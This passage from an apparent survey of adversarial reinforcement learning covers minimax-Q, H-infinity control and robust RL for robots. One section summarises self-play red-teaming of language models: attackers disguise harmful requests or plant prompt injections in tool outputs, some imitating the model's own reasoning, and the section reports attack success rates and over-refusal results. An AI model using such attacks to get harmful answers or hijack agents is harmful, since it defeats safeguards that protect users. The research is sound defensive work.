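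Minimax-Q also takes more computation per step than Q-learning, because it solves a linear program where Q-learning picks the largest of a few numbers. Littman suggested approximate solutions, or iterative methods that start from the previous answer, since each program differs only slightly from the last one for that state. Games with alternating turns don't need a linear program, because a maximum and a minimum are enough. The size of the table is harder to avoid, since it grows with the product of the two players' numbers of actions, and a table can't list every action of a motor that accepts any torque.

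### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a simple version of soccer played on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, each player chooses to stand still or move north, south, east or west, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player takes the ball. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal scores a point. The board then resets, and a randomly chosen player gets the ball.

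A good defender therefore stands where the attacker wants to go, and can block any predictable attacker indefinitely. In one position Littman shows, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south.

The game has 760 states and 25 pairs of actions, so the minimax-Q table has 19,000 entries. Littman trained four policies for one million steps each, enough to update each entry about 53 times on average. Two used minimax-Q and two used Q-learning. For each algorithm, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a second learner using the same algorithm. All four explored on 20% of steps, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate that fell from 1 to 0.01.

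Littman then froze the policies and tested each for 100,000 steps against three kinds of opponent. One moved at random, and another followed hand-built rules for scoring and blocking. The third was a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained for a million steps to beat the policy being tested. At every step a game had a 10% chance of ending in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The table gives the percentage of decided games that each policy won, with the number of decided games in brackets.

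| Policy | Against random play | Against hand-built rules | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained on random play | 99.3% (6,500) | 48.1% (4,300) | 35.0% (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, trained on minimax-Q | 99.3% (7,200) | 53.7% (5,300) | 37.5% (4,400) |
| Q-learning, trained on random play | 99.4% (11,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 0.0% (5,500) |
| Q-learning, trained on Q-learning | 99.5% (8,600) | 76.3% (3,300) | 0.0% (1,200) |

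The four policies performed similarly against the random opponent but very differently against the challengers. An optimal policy would break even with any challenger, since the game is symmetrical. The minimax-Q policies did somewhat worse than that, so they had not fully converged. The Q-learning policies never scored, mainly because they were deterministic and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

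The Q-learning policy trained against another Q-learner beat the hand-built rules 76.3% of the time, far more often than either minimax-Q policy. Littman examined its play and found that, by luck, it had learned a perfect defence against those rules. The other Q-learning policy had settled on an unsuitable strategy, and Littman thought that a slightly different opponent would have reversed their results.

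The Q-learner trained against a random opponent also finished the most games against both fixed opponents. Against the random opponent this was a strength, because it scored about 11,200 goals, compared with about 6,500 and 7,100 for the minimax-Q policies. Against the hand-built rules it finished even more games but lost three-quarters of them.

The percentages also leave out draws, which matter because the policies were trained on discounted goals and a draw is better than a loss. On goal difference, the two minimax-Q policies finished 1,290 and 1,100 behind their challengers. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner came between them, scoring nothing but conceding only 1,200. The Q-learner trained against random play finished 5,500 behind. The experiment therefore shows a clear advantage for minimax-Q when both methods train against random play, but not when both train against another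 learner.

### Random training data, worst-case policy

The two policies trained on random play had the same opponent, number of steps and settings, but different updates. The Q-learner treated the opponent's moves as part of the transition probabilities, just as the dock robot did with the worn motor's lost commands, so it learned the best response to the average of those moves. The minimax-Q learner used similar experience to estimate what follows from each opponent move separately, and prepared for the worst one.

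A designer who trains with random disturbances therefore doesn't have to optimize the average objective. If there are only a few possible disturbances and the simulator records which one occurred, random failures provide all the data needed to prepare for an adversary, so the designer doesn't have to build one.

In theory, minimax-Q learns the same values whichever opponent it trains against. The equation for V(s) takes the minimum over all the opponent's possible actions, so it doesn't depend on how likely a particular opponent is to choose each one. Those probabilities affect only how often each entry is updated, and the estimates converge to the same limit if every entry is updated infinitely often.

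After a million steps, though, the policy trained against another minimax-Q learner did slightly better than the one trained against random play, both against the hand-built rules and against its challenger. Littman attributed this to a strong opponent taking the game into the states that matter, which gives the agent more practice there. Random play wastes many updates on positions that a competent opponent would never allow.

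Training against a strong opponent can also leave gaps in what the agent learns. Littman revisited the experiment in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) and accepted the criticism that an uncooperative opponent may keep the agent from seeing much of the state space. The agent can then play very badly against a different opponent. In the 1994 program, every Q-value started at 1, the value of an immediate goal. If the opponent never tried a move, the Q-values for that move stayed at 1, and the agent treated the move as harmless.

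Littman calls the 1994 paper somewhat naive, with small experiments and no theoretical guarantees. He now prefers the guarantees of R-Max, an algorithm published in 2002. R-Max builds a model of the game and assumes the maximum reward wherever it has too little data, which leads the agent to explore unfamiliar states. It takes at most a polynomial number of clearly suboptimal steps.

Critics also asked why the agent should stop learning before the test, since an agent that keeps learning can correct a habit once an opponent exploits it. The 1994 paper had already argued that a devious opponent could teach such an agent bad habits and then exploit them. In the retrospective, Littman concedes that the split between training and testing is awkward but still thinks it reasonable to want a good policy that no longer learns.

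### Self-play between attacking and defending language models

Larger games need a neural network in place of the table. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the convergence analysis of minimax Q-learning to neural networks. Most large systems still train two learners against each other but drop the linear program. Littman warned in 1994 that two Q-learners can each settle too early on a poor response to the other. Even so, as *ACEA* (2026) recounts, self-play has produced superhuman game-playing programs without human data, though attackers have since found ways to beat some of the Go programs.

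Since 2025, several groups have applied self-play to the safety of language models. An attacker writes a prompt designed to get a harmful answer, and a defender reads it and replies. Because the players alternate moves and the defender sees the prompt first, a good defender doesn't need to randomise.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make its purpose harder to recognise. A separate classifier judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender scores for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless requests, and the attacker gets the opposite score. Both also receive smaller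 rewards that are not zero-sum, for example when the attacker preserves the purpose of the original request. Half of the requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything scores badly.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the players would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, whereas minimax-Q has a convergence proof.

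On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection from 74.2% to 37.2%. The success rate of an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation fell less, from 76% to 66%. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play.

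*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also has one model play a zero-sum game against itself. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train two separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum reward, arguing that it makes the attacker's task too easy because the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of answers rather than scoring each one alone.

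On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, their method cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Its advantage disappeared against GCG, an attack that appends unreadable strings of characters. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against their model and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Separate models and the new reward explain only part of the gain on WildJailbreak. A variant with both changes, but with single-answer scores and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's, cut the rate to 22.3%.

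Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, also use separate models but keep the main reward zero-sum. They freeze one model while the other trains, then swap. They prove that if the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, every answer it might give is safe. This follows almost immediately, since a best answer can't score worse than a refusal.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

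Four of these groups compared a defender trained on fixed attacks, or against a frozen attacker, with one trained against an attacker that also learned. The fourth group, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), trained agents in *CoER* that use tools such as email and web search. Their attacker hides instructions in the text that the tools return, which is known as prompt injection. The table gives the attack success rates, which are comparable only within each row because the groups used different models and judges.

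| Work | Attacks in the test | Fixed attacks or frozen attacker | Attacker also learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adaptive prompt injections | 31.0% | 28.1% |

A learning attacker helped in three cases and hurt in one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the co-trained defender but also refused more harmless requests. In one test, it answered 81.2% of the harmless questions, while the co-trained defender answered 94.5%. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, also kept the attack success rate to 12.7% but answered only 49.6% of disguised harmless requests. Judging defenders by attack success rate alone would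 therefore favour a model that refuses too much. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also includes harmless requests in training to prevent excessive refusal.

The choice of judge sometimes mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. When Paulus and colleagues replaced the pairwise judge with one that scored each answer separately, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%, a larger change than freezing the attacker caused.

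If two models each learn only to beat the other's latest version, they can cycle through the same strategies, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock comes back. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep earlier versions of both models and mix them into training, which lowered the attack success rate further, from 28.1% to 25.8%.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found a related problem at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, where an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders at once, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, defenders became more robust against a learning attacker than against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could refine its attacks by querying the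 defender.

OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9% of attacks of one difficult type, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. The two models differ in other ways, so self-play may not account for the whole improvement. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in a scenario excluded from the model's training.

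An attacker's success rate during training can also be misleading. *CHASE* (2026) found that over three rounds of co-training, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successful attacks became less convincing, with their rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. Over the same rounds, the defender's average harmfulness score on attacks held out from training fell from 0.272 to 0.115.

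Littman's challenger test avoids this difficulty by freezing the defender, and Zhang and colleagues ran a modern version of it. Their final defender had gone through a further stage, in which it imitated stronger models that had completed tasks safely while under attack. This brought the success rate of adaptive injections down from 25.8% to 0.2%, a much larger drop than co-training had produced. But co-training had prepared the ground, as a comparison with equal amounts of demonstration data shows:

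| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained defender | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Zhang and colleagues then froze the final defender and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. When they gave four earlier attackers two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases. All these attackers started from the same base model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that these missed.

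## Learning against a disturbing force in continuous control: the actor-disturber-critic and its successors

A person can shove the dock robot with any strength and from any direction, so minimax-Q can't list every possible shove in its tables. Control engineers already had a theory for such disturbances, and Morimoto and Doya brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000 because errors in a robot's model don't behave like random noise.

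Designers often use Gaussian noise, a fresh random push at every step, to represent whatever a model leaves out. Such pushes mostly cancel, so a hundred of them with a typical size of 1 add up to about 10. But if a robot carries a heavier parcel than its model assumes, the error acts in the same direction whenever the robot takes up the same posture, and a hundred pushes of size 1 can add up to 100. Morimoto and Doya pointed out that modelling errors can be strongly correlated in this way, so Gaussian noise may misrepresent them. They adopted H-infinity control, which limits the harm from any disturbance of a given size, whatever its pattern.

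### How much a disturbance can be amplified

H-infinity control treats the robot and its controller as an amplifier. The input is a disturbance w, and the output is an error z, which collects everything the designer wants to keep small, such as the distance from the intended path and the effort of the motors. The H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of the size of z to the size of w, where size means the square root of the squared signal added up over time. The designer picks an attenuation level η and looks for a controller that satisfies

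∫ z² dt ≤ η² ∫ w² dt

for every disturbance, if the robot starts at rest in its target position. With η = 2, the error can never be more than twice as large as the disturbance that caused it.

By the small-gain theorem, this bound also protects against modelling errors. A modelling error acts like a disturbance that depends on the robot's own behaviour, which creates a loop. The disturbance w causes an error z, and the modelling error feeds z back into w. If the controller multiplies disturbances by at most η and the modelling error multiplies z by less than 1/η, the signal shrinks on each trip round the loop and the system stays stable. With η = 2, the controller tolerates any modelling error with a gain below 0.5, even if its form is unknown.

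Finding such a controller amounts to solving a zero-sum game. Control theory counts costs instead of rewards, so the controller minimises and the disturber maximises

∫ (z² − η²w²) dt

The disturber pays η² for each unit of squared disturbance. If even the best disturber cannot push this total above zero from rest, the bound holds for every disturbance. Let V(x) be the total still to come from state x when both players play optimally, and let f(x, u, w) be the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance w. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation for this game:

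0 = min over u of max over w of { z² − η²w² + V′(x) × f(x, u, w) }

The first two terms are the rate at which cost accumulates at this instant, and the last is the rate at which the future cost changes. Under optimal play they sum to zero, because the future cost falls by the amount of cost incurred.

### A robot that drifts off its line

The equation has an exact solution when the state is a single number. Let x be the dock robot's distance from the line it should follow, with dx/dt = u + w and a cost of x² + u² − η²w². Trying V(x) = px² gives

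0 = min over u of max over w of { x² + u² − η²w² + 2px(u + w) }

No term contains both u and w, so each player can find its best move without knowing the other's. Neither needs to randomise, unlike the robot that had to guess which side to brace. The controller's best choice is u = −px, and the disturber's is w = px/η². Substituting both leaves 1 − p² + p²/η² = 0, so

p = 1 / √(1 − 1/η²)

The number p is also the controller's gain, which is how hard it steers back per unit of distance. The gain is 1.155 for η = 2 and 2.40 for η = 1.1, and the equation has no solution when η is 1 or below. No controller can beat this limit, because the robot must apply u = −w to hold its position against a steady push w, which makes its control effort alone as large as the disturbance.

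If the disturber is replaced by white noise, which is random and uncorrelated from one instant to the next, the best gain is 1, however strong the noise. Doubling the noise multiplies every controller's average cost by four, so the same controller remains the best. More noise therefore never makes the best controller more cautious, whereas a smaller penalty on the adversary's disturbance does.

| Controller | Gain | Average cost under white noise of strength 1 | Largest amplification of a disturbance |
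|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for noise | 1 | 1 | 1.414 |
| Designed for η = 2 | 1.155 | 1.01 | 1.323 |
| Designed for η = 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.41 | 1.083 |

The controller designed for noise already satisfies the bound for η = 2, since its amplification is only 1.414, so a loose bound adds little. A tight bound can help when the model is wrong. For example, if the robot's steering works at half strength and the robot also veers away from the line, the true dynamics are dx/dt = 0.5x + 0.5u. With the noise controller's gain of 1, the two terms cancel and the robot never returns to the line. With the tight bound's gain of 2.40, dx/dt = −0.7x and the robot returns quickly. The model error has a gain of 0.707, or 1/1.414, which is exactly the limit that the small-gain theorem sets for the controller designed for noise.

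*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) combines random noise and an adversary's disturbance in one model. The problem reduces to the standard linear-quadratic regulator with noise if the adversary's budget is zero, and to an H-infinity problem if the noise is zero.

For linear systems with several state variables and quadratic costs, p becomes a matrix and its equation is called a Riccati equation. An engineer who knows the system can solve it on a computer. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes how to learn both players' policies from recorded motion when the engineer doesn't know the system. Outside the linear case, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation rarely has a solution that can be written down, so reinforcement learning methods approximate one.

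### One critic, two opposed learners

Morimoto and Doya kept the actor and critic of ordinary reinforcement learning and added a disturber, a second policy that outputs the disturbance w. They also changed the reward from r to

r + η²w²

The extra term rewards the actor for withstanding a disturbance. Because the disturber minimizes the total, the term also penalizes it for large disturbances. Without this term, the disturber could always lower the total further by increasing the disturbance. If η is too small, the penalty is so weak that no policy solves the problem, as in the scalar example.

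The learners share a single temporal-difference error. Morimoto and Doya worked in continuous time, but in the step-by-step notation of ordinary actor-critic methods it is

δ = r + η²w² + γV(s′) − V(s)

At each step, the actor and the disturber add a little random noise to their outputs to explore. If δ is positive, the actor shifts its policy towards the variation it just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own. If δ is negative, both do the reverse. The two updates have the same form with opposite signs, and each learner has its own learning rate.

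For example, let r = −1, w = 0.5 and η = 2, so the augmented reward is −1 + 1 = 0. If V(s) = −5, V(s′) = −4 and γ = 0.9, then δ = −3.6 + 5 = 1.4. Suppose the actor had steered slightly further left than usual and the disturber had pushed slightly harder. The actor will now steer further left in s, and the disturber will push less hard. One of these changes may be a mistake, because δ combines the effects of both variations. The independent variations average out only over many steps, which makes learning slow.

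The noise isn't needed if the designer knows or can learn how strongly u and w affect the state. The designer can then compute the best control and the worst disturbance from the slope of V, as with u = −px and w = px/η² in the scalar example. Morimoto and Doya used this second method for their best-known result.

### Swinging up a heavier pendulum

Morimoto and Doya first tested the learners on a problem with a known solution, a pendulum close to its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear. To keep learning stable, they started from a controller that already kept the pendulum upright. With η = 2, the critic converged to the solution of the Riccati equation within 300 trials, and the actor and disturber came close to the corresponding policies.

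The harder task was to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it, with η = 0.22. A level below 1 is possible because the penalty on control effort is only 0.04u². In the scalar example, the same penalty would lower the limit from 1 to 0.2. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust and a standard controller on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, and the standard one needed fewer swings. At 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded.

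In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto measured how this robustness depends on η. All the controllers trained with a 1 kg pendulum, and the table gives the heaviest pendulum each could swing up and balance.

| η | Heaviest pendulum |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.50 kg |
| 0.45 | 2.18 kg |
| 0.50 | 2.00 kg |
| 0.55 | 1.88 kg |
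| 0.60 | 1.76 kg |
| Standard controller (no disturber) | 1.70 kg |

The benefit rises smoothly as the penalty on disturbances falls. It almost vanishes at η = 0.6, as expected from the scalar example.

These controllers all used the slope of V. The actor-disturber-critic, which learns by adding noise, was tested under milder conditions. Morimoto trained the actor and disturber in turns, so that δ would reflect only one learner's variations at a time. The controller handled 1.3 kg and a friction of 0.2, while an ordinary actor-critic failed.

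The thesis also describes a simulated robot with three links and two joints that had to stand up from a lying position. Its motors could apply 24 newton-metres and the disturber 10. Under the training conditions, the standard controller stood up in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. When Morimoto raised the friction in the hip from 0.5 to 3.0, the standard controller's successes fell to 11 while the robust controller's stayed at 17. The standard controller's drop is too large to be chance, so the robust controller was certainly steadier. But the gap of six successes under high friction could be chance, so the trials don't establish that the robust controller was better even there.

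### RARL: an adversary with a limited force

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* extended the disturber approach to neural networks in 2017. Its method, RARL, drops the penalty η²w² and limits the adversary's maximum force. In the scalar example, an adversary with a penalty pushes in proportion to the robot's distance from the line, so it hardly pushes when the robot is on course. With only a cap, the adversary can push at full strength all the time without penalty.

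Pinto and colleagues chose to apply the forces at each simulated body's weak points. The adversary pushes a one-legged hopper at the foot, a two-legged walker at both feet, and a running "half-cheetah" at the torso and both feet. The agent learns for a fixed number of rounds while the adversary's policy stays frozen, then the two switch roles, and the cycle repeats. Both learn with TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

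The adversaries learned tactics that a person can recognise. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushes a tilted pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, it pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to go faster to keep the pole up, and may run off the end of its track. Pushing the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

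Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. Even without any disturbance, RARL received a higher average reward than plain TRPO on four of the five tasks, and the two were about equal on the cart and pole. RARL policies also performed better under most changes in body mass and friction, although the adversary had only applied forces during training. They also outperformed the TRPO baseline against new adversaries trained to defeat the finished policies. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable.

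### M2TD3: an adversary that picks the physics

Later tests were less favourable to RARL. Its low worst-case score in the tests by Zouitine and colleagues may partly reflect the mismatch between its training forces and the test conditions. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues removed this mismatch in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), which introduced M2TD3, by giving RARL's adversary control of the same physical parameters that they varied in the tests.

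M2TD3 assumes that the unknown parameters, written ω, stay fixed during an episode. Its critic estimates Q(s, a, ω), the value of action a in state s under parameters ω. Each update changes the actor's policy to raise this estimate and changes ω to lower it. A single guess at the worst ω could get stuck, for instance on a very light body when a very heavy one would be worse. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and trains the actor against whichever is currently the worst. It randomly resamples any candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum with unknown mass, five candidates gave a worst-case return of 822, compared with 577 for a single candidate.

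Tanabe and colleagues compared the methods on 19 tasks with one to three unknown parameters and trained ten policies per method on each task. They estimated each policy's worst-case performance by testing it at 10 to 1,000 parameter settings and taking the lowest average return. M2-DDPG, M3DDPG and their version of RARL use DDPG, an older and less stable learning algorithm than TD3, which M2TD3 is built on.

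| Worst-case return | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2-DDPG | M3DDPG | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 3,840 | 3,510 | 1,280 | 490 | −1,240 |
| Pendulum | 822 | 318 | 649 | 109 | 153 |
| Walker | 2,830 | 2,190 | 1,190 | 890 | 90 |
| Half-cheetah, narrow parameter range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 4,510 | 1,260 | −520 |

M2-DDPG beat RARL on all 19 tasks, so RARL's weakness can't come only from training on the wrong kind of disturbance. Tanabe and colleagues attribute it to RARL's alternating updates. The critic may matter too, since M2-DDPG's critic takes ω into account, unlike RARL's.

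M3DDPG assumes that the adversary can choose new parameters at every step. M2-DDPG, which treats them as fixed within an episode, did better than M3DDPG on 17 of 19 tasks.

M2TD3 had better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 13 tasks and worse on six, including both tasks with narrow parameter ranges. When the physics can vary only a little, a policy that does well on average also does well in the worst case, and training for average performance is easier.

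### How training can drive a system out of control

An example from Tanabe and colleagues shows how alternating updates can fail. One player picks x to maximise y² − x² + 3xy, and the other picks y to minimise it. Both do best at zero. If they start at y = 1 and take turns giving their best response, each move lands further from zero than the last. The best x is 1.5 times y, and the best y is −1.5 times x, so x becomes 1.5, y becomes −2.25, x becomes −3.375 and y becomes 5.06. If both instead move at once, in small steps along the slope, they spiral in to zero. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from zero shrinks by about 15% per step.

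In a physical system, the consequences are worse than a poor policy. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear systems with quadratic costs, the simplest setting in which RARL could be expected to work. In one of their examples, the controller acts in proportion k to the state x and the adversary in proportion l:

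next x = (2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15l) × x

cost of the step = (1 + k² − 2.07l²) × x²

The system is stable if the bracketed expression in the first line lies between −1 and 1. The last term of the second line is the adversary's penalty. The equilibrium is at about k = 5.50 and l = 0.88.

Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 with no disturbance. The bracket is 0.63, so x shrinks quickly and the controller looks safe. The designer then freezes the controller and trains the adversary. As l approaches 2.47, the bracket approaches 1, so x hardly shrinks and the costs continue almost indefinitely. Even after the penalty, the adversary gains 9.5x² per step, so its total gain has no upper limit and training pushes l into the unstable region.

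Starting at k = 6.6 avoids this trap because the adversary's training then settles at l = −2.56. Trouble comes in the next phase, when the designer freezes the adversary and trains the controller. The frozen adversary still incurs its penalty, which lowers the objective the controller minimizes. As k falls towards 2.92, the bracket again approaches 1, and each step adds about −4x² to that objective. The longer the disturbance lasts, the more the controller gains, so it learns to weaken its own control until the system becomes unstable. In both phases, the learner exploits an opponent whose policy is fixed.

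Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that the controller converges to the equilibrium, and the system stays stable throughout training, if two conditions hold. First, the initial controller must already keep its amplification of disturbances below the required level, which is a stronger condition than keeping the undisturbed system stable. Second, the adversary must train to its best response after each small change to the controller.

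The starting point seems to matter more than the update schedule. In their simulations, updating both players at once usually worked from a suitable start, even with equal step sizes, though they could not prove that it always does. Some schedules with several adversary updates per controller update still failed from such a start. To find a suitable start, they first adjusted the controller from k = 4.6 to reduce its H-infinity norm. They then introduced the adversary, and alternating single steps converged quickly. The method requires computing or estimating that norm, which is routine for a linear system but much harder for a neural network.

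The schedule also determines which game the agent and adversary play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that training the adversary to convergence before each update of the agent produces a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. Updating both at the same rate corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. The two games have the same solution in the scalar example, but their solutions can differ with neural networks. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a compromise in which the controller and disturber learn at different rates, so that the disturber stays close to its best response without starting afresh each time.

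### An adversary that learns too fast

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem with neural-network training. When a system is hard to stabilise, learning to knock it over is easier than learning to keep it upright, so the adversary soon becomes too strong and the agent spends its training on the ground. To prevent this, the paper imposes a stability condition from control theory as a constraint during training.

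Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded this effect in a walking robot. In a sample of 50,000 training steps under RARL, the robot was often low, tilted and almost motionless. They therefore changed the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R), where R grows as the robot gets closer to falling, for example when its torso drops below a set height. The adversary then gets less reward for pushing a robot that is already close to falling. On the walking task, this gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored the risk. An adversary that pushed harder in risky states badly destabilised training.

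This helps the robot learn, but it also teaches the adversary to avoid attacks like that of the person on the dock, who waits until the robot has two feet in the air before disturbing it. The game is also no longer zero-sum, so its solution doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

The critics can also become too pessimistic. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. An adversary makes the estimates less certain, and the critics may disagree widely. If one gives 10 and the other 4, the algorithm uses 4, and doing this repeatedly makes every state look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues add a penalty for large disagreements between the critics. *UACER* (2025) instead uses more critics and accounts for their uncertainty when combining their estimates.

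### A quadrotor in the wind

*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) returns to the penalty used in 2000 and trains a controller and a disturber with TD3. As in the actor-disturber-critic, the two share their critics, and one learns to raise the critics' estimate while the other learns to lower it. TD3's critics take the actions as inputs, so the method can calculate how each action should change instead of relying on noise to find out.

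The method, called RDDPG, also adjusts η during training. It keeps a running estimate J of the total cost minus the disturber's penalty. If J is above zero, the algorithm raises η to penalize disturbances more heavily. If J is below zero, the controller is coping well, and the algorithm lowers η to allow stronger disturbances. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess a value for η in advance.

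Lee and Lee tested RDDPG on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, which had to follow a moving target along three paths. During training, the disturber could push the drone in any direction. In the tests, random winds replaced the disturber. The table gives averages over the three paths. The cost includes distance from the target, speed errors and tilt, and lower is better.

| Wind limit | RDDPG: cost | DDPG: cost | TD3: cost | RDDPG: distance from target | DDPG: distance from target |
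|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | −9.1 | −7.6 | −5.9 | 0.17 m | 0.12 m |
| 10 m/s | −8.9 | −7.3 | −0.9 | 0.18 m | 0.15 m |
| 15 m/s | −8.3 | −5.9 | 2.5 | 0.22 m | 0.23 m |
| 20 m/s | −4.8 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |

RDDPG had the lowest cost in every test, but DDPG stayed closer to the target in light wind. Lee and Lee suggest that DDPG did this with large tilts and oscillations, which made it vulnerable to strong wind.

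The standard methods also trained in wind, but only up to 5 m/s, because they failed to learn reasonable policies in stronger wind. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of training against an adversary from the benefit of training with larger forces. It also includes no other adversarial method.

The link to H-infinity control is looser than it appears from the formulas. When J is zero or less, the ratio of cost to squared disturbance is at most η², but only for the particular disturber that the algorithm learned. The cost also includes a fixed bonus for every step in the air, so the total cost can be negative even when the drone follows its target badly.

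### Paying by the ratio

A year later, the same two researchers removed η altogether. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) introduces CoDRA, in which the controller minimises and the adversary maximises

total cost ÷ total squared disturbance

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. For a linear system that starts at rest and has quadratic costs, the cost exactly quadruples, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder and has to time its pushes better instead. CoDRA's training rule uses the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. The controller's update keeps its usual direction because the denominator depends only on the adversary, apart from a small indirect effect that the method ignores.

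Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with six other methods, using 20 training runs for each. The harder of their two tasks was to balance two poles, one on top of the other, on a moving cart. The adversary could push the upper pole with a force of up to 5. In the tests, a constant force replaced the adversary.

| Constant force | CoDRA: cost | Lowest cost among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
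| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in at least 54% with RARL and the other main baselines. At a force of 6, which was stronger than any used in training, CoDRA failed in 78% of episodes. Training with random forces and no learning adversary was the best alternative to CoDRA under weak forces. It also did nearly as well as CoDRA when the poles' masses changed, and CoDRA's lower average cost in that test could be due to chance.

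On the easier task, balancing a single pole, CoDRA lost its advantage. Its cost without disturbance was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for ordinary DDPG. RARL and DDPG also did slightly better under the largest force. An episode on this task doesn't end when the pole falls, so an aggressive adversary can't shorten the controller's practice, and there is less reason to restrain the adversary.

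Lee and Lee don't claim an H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio describes one learned adversary and not the worst possible disturbance. The tests didn't search for the worst disturbance either. On the harder task, CoDRA's cost still rose to 6.17 when the lower pole had half its usual mass and the upper pole had double. The best method in that test had a cost of 1.65. It had trained against an adversary that replaced the controller's action on 10% of steps instead of applying an outside force.

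## Preparing for occasional loss of control, by fault or by attack

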